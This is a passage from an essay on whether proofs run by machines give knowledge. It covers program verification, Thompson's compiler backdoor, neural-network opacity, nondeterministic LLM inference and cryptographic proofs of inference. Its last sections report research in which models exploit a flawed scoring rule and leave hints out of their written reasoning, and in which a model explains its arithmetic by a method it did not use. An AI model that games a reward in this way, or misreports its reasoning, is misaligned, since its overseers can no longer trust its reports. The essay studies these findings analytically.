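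Separating the search for a proof from the checking of it can reduce how much needs testing. In 2005, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in which a general-purpose proof system checked every step. A person who accepts the theorem on this basis can rely on a small, fixed program that checks proofs of all kinds, and that other people can study at leisure, instead of a large program written specially for the problem. This answers much of the worry about whether Appel and Haken wrote their program carefully enough, but a machine still has to run the checker.

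### The argument from physics

The physicists David Deutsch and Artur Ekert and the philosopher Rossella Lupacchini went further than Tymoczko in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* (2000). They accept that mathematical truths don't depend on the laws of nature, but argue that our knowledge of those truths does. A proof, they argue, is a physical process, so the physics of whatever carries it out determines what it can establish and how reliably.

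One of their examples is a quantum device called the square root of NOT. Given a 0 or a 1, it returns either digit with equal probability. But if we connect two of them and don't look at what passes between them, they always turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Two ordinary random devices could never do this. In quantum mechanics, each possible step has a complex number whose size, squared, is the probability of the step. Here the number is (1 + *i*)/2 for keeping the digit and (1 − *i*)/2 for flipping it, where *i* is the square root of −1. A 0 can end up as 0 if both devices keep it or both flip it. Multiplying the numbers along these two routes gives *i*/2 and −*i*/2, which cancel out. It can end up as 1 if only one device flips it. Those two routes give ½ each, which add up to 1, so a 0 always becomes a 1.

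Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini think logicians are entitled to add this operation to logic because a physical model of it exists. On their view, nobody could have found out by pure thought which operations are available for computing and proving things.

They seem to be right about which proofs people can have, because physics determines what anyone can build, and so which calculations anyone can finish. But it doesn't follow that physics makes a proof valid. The cancellation in the last example is ordinary arithmetic with complex numbers, and it would be just as correct in a universe where no such device could exist. We know from physics that certain devices follow that arithmetic, which is a fact about the medium used for the calculation.

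Quantum computers make Burge's position harder to apply, however. Appel and Haken could in principle have stopped their computer at configuration 734 and inspected its working, whereas looking at the intermediate state of a quantum calculation generally ruins the calculation. The user may know which operation comes next and why the method is sound, but she can't read through the steps afterwards as she could with a page of long multiplication.

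### What depends on the answer

Tymoczko and Burge agree about most of what matters in practice. Both think that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem. Both can accept that the computer must have worked properly, that evidence of a fault would be a reason to stop believing the result, and that people should test machines before relying on them. The chance that Appel and Haken's computer made a mistake doesn't depend on which of them is right.

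Tymoczko and Burge differ over what a person needs before she may believe a computer. Tymoczko thinks she needs evidence that computers of this kind are reliable. Burge thinks she is entitled to believe it until she has a reason not to, provided that it is carrying out reasoning she understands. The two views rarely differ in practice, because almost everyone who uses a computer has plenty of evidence that computers work. But an engineer who has to say how likely a flight computer is to give a wrong answer needs failure rates, which Burge's entitlement doesn't provide. For her, the machine's reliability is a premise even if Burge is right about mathematicians.

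The disagreement matters more when nobody understands the procedure. If computers are scientific instruments, as Tymoczko thought, then an opaque program gives the same kind of support as one that people understand, provided its record is equally good. On Burge's view, the two give different kinds of support because the opaque program is in the same position as the genius. Duede and Davey extend his view to neural networks for this reason.

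## Whether a proof about a program covers the machine that runs it

Tymoczko's premise that careful programs give true results covered both the procedure and the machine. For many programs, a proof can replace the part about the procedure. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much we can conclude about a real computer from such a proof.

### A proof about a loop

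This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, for any *n* that is zero or more:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

For *n* = 4, *s* goes from 0 to 1, 3, 6 and 10. Nobody can try every *n*, so the proof uses an *invariant*, which is a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the "while" line. Here the invariant is that *s* is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *i*, and *i* is at most *n*.

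The invariant is true at the start, when *s* and *i* are both 0. Suppose it is true at the beginning of some round. The round happens only if *i* is less than *n*, so *i* is still at most *n* after the program adds 1 to it. The program then adds the new *i* to *s*, so *s* is now the sum up to the new *i*, and the invariant is true again. The loop must end, because *i* goes up by 1 each time. When it ends, *i* is no longer less than *n*, and by the invariant it is at most *n*, so it equals *n*. Therefore *s* is the sum from 1 to *n*.

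So if *n* is a whole number and at least 0 when the program starts, the program will stop with the right sum in *s*. The proof covers infinitely many cases, but it is about the whole numbers of arithmetic, which have no upper limit, while the integers in most programming languages have one. In Java, the usual kind of integer has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, gives the example of a program that adds 1 to its input. If the input is the largest integer, the result "wraps around" to −2,147,483,648.

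The same thing happens to the loop. For *n* = 65,535, a Java version gives 2,147,450,880, which is right. For *n* = 65,536, it gives −2,147,450,880 instead of 2,147,516,416. Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof is about a program whose variables can hold numbers of any size. We could repair the proof by requiring *n* to be at most 65,535 and proving that *s* then never gets too large. According to Hähnle, most verification tools let their users reason with unlimited integers anyway. This is generally incorrect, but people usually intend their programs for inputs where it makes no difference, and even multiplication with wraparound is surprisingly hard to specify.

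### Proofs without readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program proofs would never make anyone confident in real software. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues listen to its proof, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use the result without running into contradictions. The proof alone does little to convince them. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object after long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The evidence favoured the Americans only after a third group reached the American result with another proof.

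Program proofs don't get this treatment. Even for a small program, the proof can fill dozens of pages with tedious steps, and it may not help with a program that differs by one line. "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification," De Millo and colleagues wrote. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". He would have to take the result on faith. They also thought the message would never appear for real programs.

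They were wrong about that, as the operating-system kernel described below shows. They also underestimated how much of the checking a machine could do. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, replied that programmers can make a proof easier by planning for it, that such proofs rarely need much ingenuity, and that automatic checking might catch the bad ones. A program can check a proof however tedious it is, but people then have to trust the checker, and proof checkers have had errors too.

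De Millo and colleagues' argument about specifications has held up better, because people still have to read specifications even though machines can now check proofs. They pointed out that no proof covers the step from what people informally want to an exact specification. The specifications of working software are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll program, for instance, had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof that a program matches its specification is valuable only if people developed the two independently, but when a program fails, they often change one to fit the other.

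### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and his colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. To him, the proofs in mathematics journals were only sketches of formal proofs, and the social process was a way of finding out which sketches were good. His own objection, in *Program Verification* (1988), would apply even if every program proof had a thousand careful readers. It goes roughly like this:

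1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by proof, what a computer will do when it runs a program.
2. Proof can give certainty about algorithms, because they are logical structures.
3. A running program is a cause in a physical machine, and we can know what physical causes will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So nobody can guarantee, by proof, what a computer will do when it runs a program.

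He accused supporters of verification of equivocating on the word "program" by proving things about programs in one sense and then claiming to have proved them about programs in the other.

The conclusion seems to follow, but it matters only if somebody believed the first premise. Fetzer had in mind the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. Barwise left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted Hoare's sentence, as the mathematician Richard Dudley complained in a letter. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* also quotes Hoare as expecting "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", and only once somebody had established that the program, the compiler and the hardware were all correct. Elsewhere Hoare called computers "mathematical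 machines", but added that all the actual evidence was against this. So even Hoare, the best example of somebody who held the first premise, seems to have had reservations about it.

Three defenders of verification, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarised Fetzer's argument in much the same way as above. Barwise reports that Fetzer accepted their summary on condition that the first premise described what supporters of verification believed. The three defenders did not believe it. They said they were doing a kind of physical science that aimed to predict accurately what computers would do.

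### Models and machines

Barwise thought that this conceded too much, because proofs about programs are still mathematics. They are proofs about a mathematical model of a computer, and what we learn from them about a real computer depends on how well the model fits it. The same is true whenever people apply mathematics. Dudley's letter gives the example of a satellite's orbit, which somebody might predict very accurately without claiming to have proved where the satellite will be. Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models, and he thought that Fetzer's opponents were more prone to it than Fetzer was. But he saw no special problem with computers, which are if anything easier to model than most physical things because people designed them.

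Hähnle similarly distinguishes a "program", which is a mathematical object, from "code", which a machine executes. He says Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code but wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs. Verifying programs could still be pointless if the code often behaved differently, but Hähnle thinks it rarely does, because compiling and loading are automatic and introduce few errors, and hardware corrects many of its own. The silent faults that Google and Meta found in about one chip in a thousand suggest that he is slightly too optimistic about hardware. The blogger egdaylight sides with Fetzer and complains that researchers who claim to verify whole systems still confuse the mathematical program with the electronic one.

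Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible. A specification such as "the program stops or it doesn't" is true whatever happens, so every program meets it, including one running on a real machine, and the proof takes one line. This refutes the claim taken literally, but the specification excludes nothing, so the proof gives nobody a reason to rely on the machine.

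One can also turn Fetzer's argument against itself, but I think this works only against a stronger claim than he needed. He reached his conclusion by deduction, using a physical brain, so if no deduction is certain once a physical thing carries it out, his own isn't certain either. But he could admit, as Hume would have insisted, that his brain might have made a mistake, and still say that his argument was valid. His conclusion is about what deduction can prove about physical events, and he didn't need to predict one to reach it.

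The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was among those who wrote to the journal in 1989 to object. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says the argument is valid only against someone who thinks verification lets us give up testing altogether. He compares program proofs to Einstein's *E* = *mc*², which is a theorem of a mathematical theory and also relates to events in the real world.

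Fetzer's conclusion is still true after these replies, but few people had denied it. Barwise thought the gap between the program and the world around it was larger than the gap between the program and the machine. A complete proof that a system was correct would need a model of its surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and whether they can use a mouse. He wrote that modelling the computer is easy by comparison. The University at Buffalo's reading list mentions a case from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith in which a system mistook the moon for a missile. The system could have made the same mistake even with a perfect chip and a perfectly verified program.

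### Which function a machine computes

When the Java loop returns a negative number for 65,536, it breaks the rules of arithmetic but follows the rules of Java. As with Dewhurst's altered gate, the circuits alone don't determine which rules they should follow.

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a general argument of this kind in the early 1980s. He published only a long footnote about it, but *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets it out from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. Suppose "nultiplication" gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below some limit *N* and gives 0 otherwise, where *N* is far larger than any number anyone will ever enter. Everything a calculator has ever done fits both functions, so what makes it a device for multiplying rather than nultiplying?

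Kripke rejects the natural answer that it would always give the product if it had enough memory and never broke down. He argues that to break down is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't determine what a calculator is supposed to do. We can say only that it is malfunctioning *as a multiplier* or *as a nultiplier*. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes the resulting circle. Finding out which function a machine computes requires disregarding its breakdowns, which we can recognise only if we already know the function.

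The flawed Pentium is a real example. We could define a function that agrees with division except where the missing table entries change the result, and the chip computed that function perfectly. The chip was faulty because Intel designed and sold it to divide.

Stabler (1987) rejects this argument in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, saying that a small addition to the usual account of physical computation avoids the circle. He considers a wire that passes on however many electrical pulses it receives. Under normal conditions, the laws of physics ensure that the output equals the input, so he counts the wire as computing the function that returns its input. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, supposes that the wire can't carry more than ten pulses. It might then be a poor device for returning its input, or an excellent one for computing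 a function that returns its input up to ten and 0 for anything larger. Physics can explain why no pulses come out when more than ten go in, but it can't determine whether that is a failure. Stabler can appeal to normal conditions, but Ramos-Díaz thinks nobody can say what is normal for this wire without already assuming which function it computes.

Kripke thought that for machines people build, the designers' intentions determine which function the machine computes. (His 1982 book on Wittgenstein addresses the harder question of what makes it true that the designers meant multiplication.) So nobody can judge a machine by its record alone. Counting its correct results requires a specification, as a proof does, but doesn't require knowing the procedure.

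### What the source code doesn't show

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. A proof about the source code may not apply to those instructions, because the compiler may contain mistakes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that somebody could also alter a compiler to mistranslate code on purpose.

He described a compiler that secretly adds a way past the password check whenever it translates a computer's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. But people normally use an existing version of a compiler to translate the source code of the next one, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise when it is translating a compiler and add both alterations to the result. The attacker can then delete them from the source code. Every compiler built with this one will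 still have the alterations, even though they appear in no program's source code.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", a rule hardly anyone could follow. He suggests at the start of the lecture that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

One partial remedy is to translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and its output doesn't vary from run to run, the second translation should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. Any difference has to be explained. Even if the two match, both compilers might contain the same alteration, but an attacker would have had to tamper with both.

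Another remedy is a verified compiler, which comes with a proof that the instructions it produces will behave as the source code requires. The best known is CompCert, for the language C. Paulson mentions a study in which researchers tested several C compilers and found bugs in CompCert only in its unverified parts. This is good evidence that verification protects against ordinary mistakes. It is a weaker answer to Thompson, because compiling CompCert and checking its proof both require other programs.

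### What people still test in a verified kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein and colleagues (2009) announced a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the system and a few other parts were correct, and proved everything else. The project later reduced its assumptions, and seL4's website now says that users don't need to trust the compiler.

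A verification's *trusted base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for the verification to hold. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, which programmers wrote directly as machine instructions. People review the unproved code by hand. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that the hardware is running within its operating conditions, so it does not cover an overheated chip.

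A post on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains that every function in the kernel's C file has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs. If a function that runs has neither a proof nor an assumption, the overall proof fails. Readers can therefore start from the list of assumptions to see what could still go wrong, which most software doesn't provide.

Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the seL4 team still tests the code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to find out whether it does what people expected. If it didn't, the specification would be wrong, since the code has been proved to meet it. seL4's website also warns that users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has yet stated and proved.

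### A hundred million attempts to break a verified program

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the blogger kirancodes reported an attempt to break lean-zip, a file compression library. Ten AI agents had written it and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

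kirancodes used the language model Claude to attack the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it misbehaves. The blogger first removed the theorems and the documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code that it could tell was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 runs.

They found no memory faults in the verified code, such as reading or writing outside the space set aside for some data. But they found one in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then reads a file into a space that may be far too small. As in the Java loop, the calculation is right for unlimited integers but can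 go wrong for the machine's fixed-size ones. The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote.

The other fault was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary program unzip checks the stated size first. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues had a similar worry about Euclid, a language for verified programs, whose designers had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verification to rule them out.

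Both faults were outside what the proofs covered, as kirancodes points out. But it isn't clear how much the proofs had to do with the lack of faults found in the code they did cover. The tools mainly looked for crashes and misuse of memory, and Lean prevents many such mistakes even in unverified programs. The theorem that decompression returns the original data rules out a different kind of error, and on its own it doesn't rule out much, because a library that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The other proofs, which cover steps of the compression method, partly make up for this, but somebody still had to decide what to prove.

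### What the proof guarantees

A program proof therefore guarantees that if every part of the trusted base works correctly, every run that meets the stated conditions will give a result that meets the specification. Suppose the trusted base has *k* parts, and part *j* has a probability *q*ⱼ of failing during a given run. A wrong result requires at least one part to fail, so its probability is at most *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ. Unlike the calculations about repeated runs, this bound doesn't require the failures to be independent.

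To trust the sum from the corrected Java loop, we would have to trust the compiler, the chip and whatever checked the proof. If their probabilities of failure were 5, 2 and 1 in a million (figures invented for illustration), the probability of a wrong sum would be at most 8 in a million for *n* between 0 and 65,535. The proof does not cover larger values of *n*.

Fetzer was right that nobody can prove figures like these, because they have to come from experience with compilers and chips. But such experience is easier to collect than experience with one program. A chip that adds correctly in millions of other programs probably adds correctly in this one, whereas somebody could test the original loop on every *n* up to 65,535 without seeing it fail.

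## What a trained model's output lacks

Even if a network answers 418 for 17 × 24, when the correct answer is 408, somebody could prove that the code running it is correct. The proof would be equally valid for either answer, because it is about how the code combines the weights, not about multiplication.

### A model with three weights

A model small enough to write out shows where the gap is. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *ua* + *vb* + *w*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are its weights. We train it on 10 × 10 = 100, 10 × 20 = 200 and 20 × 10 = 200. The only weights that fit all three examples are *u* = 10, *v* = 10 and *w* = −100. For 17 × 24, the model returns 170 + 240 − 100 = 310.

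Training worked as intended here, reducing the error on the examples to zero. Training is not mysterious in larger networks either, and Duede and Davey point out that beginners often write the central part of a training program themselves. The arithmetic that turned 17 and 24 into 310 is also correct, and anyone can repeat it. But nobody has given a reason to think that 10*a* + 10*b* − 100 is the product of *a* and *b*.

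For this model, we can work out when the answer is right. The difference between the product and the model's answer is *ab* − 10*a* − 10*b* + 100, which equals (*a* − 10)(*b* − 10), so the model is right when at least one of the numbers is 10 and wrong otherwise. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows how to do the corresponding algebra. People can check its training program and its arithmetic much as they can for the small model, but they lack an argument that the function it has learned gives true answers.

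### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result, and *essentially* opaque if her nature prevents her from knowing them all. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) applies the stronger notion to many AI systems, whose computations are too fast and complex for people to grasp how the systems reach their results.

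This definition alone doesn't separate a neural network from Appel and Haken's program, because nobody could follow every step of either. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A system is *algorithmically* transparent if people know and understand the procedure it follows, and *structurally* transparent if they can see how its code carries out that procedure. Transparency of the *run* means knowing what happened on a particular machine on a particular occasion. Appel and Haken's program was transparent in its algorithm and its code, but no person could survey the run. On the flawed Pentium, knowing the algorithm and reading the code of one's own program would not have been enough to know what happened in the run.

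An engineer can record every multiplication in a trained network's run and print out all the weights, which Duede and Davey call a numerically trivial kind of transparency. She still can't say what procedure the weights amount to. Duede and Davey conclude that the network is also structurally opaque, because without a known algorithm there is nothing to compare the code with. This seems slightly too strong, since the code that runs a network is usually short and readable, and the opaque part is the table of numbers it reads in.

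Koskinen argues that scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they couldn't check, but they can hold those colleagues responsible for carelessness or fraud. Because they can't hold an instrument responsible, they generally accept one they don't understand only if a trustworthy person understands it and answers for it. With the Pentium there were such people, and they could find the five missing entries. When a network outputs 418, its developers can retrain it, but they usually can't point to the entry that was wrong. A company can still accept liability for a model's mistakes, as an insurer might, without anyone understanding them.

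### A network that has never misclassified a graph

Duede and Davey test what opacity does to knowledge with an imaginary mathematician. She trains a network on graphs that she knows can be coloured with four colours and on others that she knows can't. It then classifies new graphs, and it has never made a mistake on any graph. She gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, and a minute later it reports that all of them can be coloured. Their argument is roughly this:

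1. A computer's output can directly give someone a priori mathematical knowledge only if what the computer does is mathematically transparent to her.
2. She can't say how the network evaluates a graph, even if she knows which graph it is evaluating.
3. So its output gives her no a priori warrant, only strong inductive support.

The same argument applies if the network classifies configurations as reducible or not, which is what Appel and Haken's program had to do.

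Suppose the owner of a multiplication network compares it with long multiplication on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and finds no disagreement. She now has an excellent reason to accept its answer to 17 × 24, even though she has learned nothing about how the network works. But her reason comes from long multiplication, which had already given her the answer, so the network has added nothing. This case is consistent with Duede and Davey's claim that transparency is necessary, because they restrict that claim to knowledge that comes *directly* from the opaque system.

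Transparency isn't sufficient either, since the model with three weights is completely transparent and usually wrong. Appel and Haken were entitled to their conclusion because they had an argument that their procedure would detect reducible configurations. Understanding a procedure matters because that is normally how people come to have such an argument. If somebody proved that a network was right on every configuration, without finding anything that deserved to be called its algorithm, the proof would supply the missing justification.

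Duede and Davey's claim is about the kind of support a mathematician has, not its strength, and inductive support need not be weak. She might reasonably bet more on a network with a perfect record over millions of hard cases than on a tired colleague's 60-page proof.

### Adding a proof checker

Duede and Davey then argue that the stronger warrant is still available if the opaque system produces a proof as well as a claim. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but it must be a list or tree of statements in a formal language, so that a separate program can check that it starts from genuine axioms and that each later statement follows by an accepted rule. This checker is transparent, because its users could in principle say at any moment which inference it is checking and which rule it is testing there. If it finds no error, they know that a correct proof exists and that the claim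 is therefore true, regardless of how the system found the proof.

A proof checker can verify a language model's result only if the model outputs the proof. If the model outputs only the claim that it has proved something, the checker has nothing to check, and support for the claim is inductive again.

The claim is open to the same dispute over whether a machine's reliability is a premise. Someone who rejected Burge's view of Appel and Haken's computer would also deny that a checker gives a priori knowledge. But whatever kind of warrant Appel and Haken got from a program they understood, people can get the same kind from a checker they understand, even when a network wrote the proof. They still have to read the statement that was proved, because a checker can't determine whether it is the one they cared about.

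Sometimes no long proof is necessary. Duede and Davey describe a search for large *cap sets*. In the case they discuss, the points are lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A language model wrote programs to generate such sets, another program scored the results, and the model was given the best programs to build on. This produced a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. For any two points, exactly one third point would break the rule, so checking the set means confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that this third point is not in the set.

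Most questions that people ask language models, such as whether a summary is fair or a drug is safe for a particular patient, have no answer that can be formally proved. Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could work outside mathematics.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

People who try to repeat a language model's arithmetic can get different answers. Some of this variation comes from chance in how the software picks each piece of text, or *token*. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes that chance by making the software always take the most probable token, but the answers still vary.

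The underlying reason is rounding. Computers usually run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

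The rounding in a model's answer varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The best way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, and so on how many other people are using the server. People often attribute the variation to the many parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a processor, gave identical results every time.

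In the Lab's experiment, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With the replacement routines, a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

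If rounding shifts each candidate token's score by at most *ε*, it can change which token ranks first only when the top two scores were within 2*ε* of each other. But one changed token affects everything generated after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

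Repeatable inference is therefore possible, and the remaining problem is mostly speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the fixed-order approach, but suggests that it is used mainly for debugging and verification because it is slow. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 per cent more output per second from controlling the sizes of the calculations instead of rewriting every routine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia processors exactly in software, so an auditor with the right records may not need the same hardware.

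Removing the variation doesn't make the answers more accurate, since 1,000 identical answers can all be wrong. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace don't contradict each other, because Queens is part of New York City. Whether the answers vary isn't evidence of whether the model has learned the fact.

### When the serving software is at fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in execution that looked like a decline in the model itself. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16 per cent of requests to one model at the worst hour. Another occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler, could make the software drop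 the most probable token when choosing the next one.

The company's usual tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also affected different users at different times, and a bad answer from a broken server looks much like an ordinary bad answer from a working one. Likewise, a user of the network that answers 418 has no specification for each answer, so she can't tell from the output whether the weights or the server was at fault.

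### Proving which model ran

A customer of a hosted model can't normally tell whether the provider used a cheaper model or cut the answer short. A cryptographic proof of inference lets her check. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produce it from her prompt. In symbols, *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *y* is the answer, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed used to pick tokens.

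The method works because checking arithmetic can take much less work than doing it. Schoolchildren used to check sums by "casting out nines". To check 17 × 24, they added up the digits of each number until one digit was left, which gives 8 and 6. Multiplying these gives 48, which reduces to 3 in the same way, so the right answer must also reduce to 3. The number 408 does, but 418 reduces to 4, so it must be wrong. A cheat who knows the check could offer 417, which is wrong but passes. Cryptographic systems therefore use much stronger checks and make the prover commit to the intermediate numbers before it can know which checks will be used.

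These proofs were recently too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens. The proof for this model is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable does not keep the weights secret, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs that do keep them secret. Anthropic's FlashProve also keeps them secret. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion weights but by default proves only one token at a time.

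A proof needs an exactly defined function, so Solberg replaces the floating-point model with one that uses only whole numbers. The replacement chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. The proof is about the replacement, so anyone who relies on the original model's test results needs further evidence that they also apply to the replacement. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, also uses whole numbers, and got exactly the same output from a model with 106 billion weights when running it across three machines as on one. Karim cautions that "exactness here is to the reference, not a better model".

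It is easy to prove, without any cryptography, that the model with three weights returns 310 when given 17 and 24, because 10 × 17 + 10 × 24 − 100 = 310. The proof is valid, but the model's answer is wrong, because 17 × 24 = 408. In the formula for a proof of inference, the specification is *F*, the function that the weights define, so the proof does not establish whether *F* gives true answers. Hellas' *Three Solutions to Nondeterminism in AI* distinguishes verifying a computation from verifying a task. For a task like proving a theorem, the customer can check the result and need not care which model produced it.

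Verified execution helps indirectly. A model's track record supports its next answer only if the same model produces that answer. During Anthropic's serving faults, some users were in effect getting answers from a system that nobody had tested. A proof of inference would confirm that an answer came from the model with the track record, although it can't improve that record.

### Is written reasoning a derivation?

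Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes out the long multiplication for 17 × 24, a reader can check each line, and the lines are a derivation regardless of what wrote them. But they may not describe how the model arrived at 408. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it describes how the model reached its answer.

Experiments have found that a model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39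 per cent. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on almost every question, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of ordinary questions. For example, they asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on. The two experiments measure different things, so Sonnet's low rate here doesn't offset its poor result with the hints.

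*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without written working. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation correctly derives 95 but doesn't describe what the network did.

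A model can answer most of these questions without writing anything down. When the answer needs many steps, the model may have to use the text as a person uses paper, and the text is then more likely to show what produced the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working them out. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that the models' reasoning nearly always showed their use of these hints.

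How much faithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the text. Someone who checks every line of the multiplication doesn't need it, because the lines support 408 regardless of what produced them. Faithfulness matters to someone who accepts a medical recommendation without checking it because the reasoning looks careful, or who uses the text to predict what the model will do next. Faithful reasoning can still be bad reasoning, as with the child who accurately shows how she got 102.

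### Proofs from inside the network

Researchers may be able to supply the missing argument by working out what the weights do, as the algebra did for the three-weight model. We can prove how accurate that model is on two-digit numbers by trying all 8,100 pairs, or by noticing that it is right only when at least one of the numbers is 10, which happens for 90 + 90 − 1 = 179 pairs, or about 2.2 per cent. The second proof is much shorter because it uses an understanding of the model.

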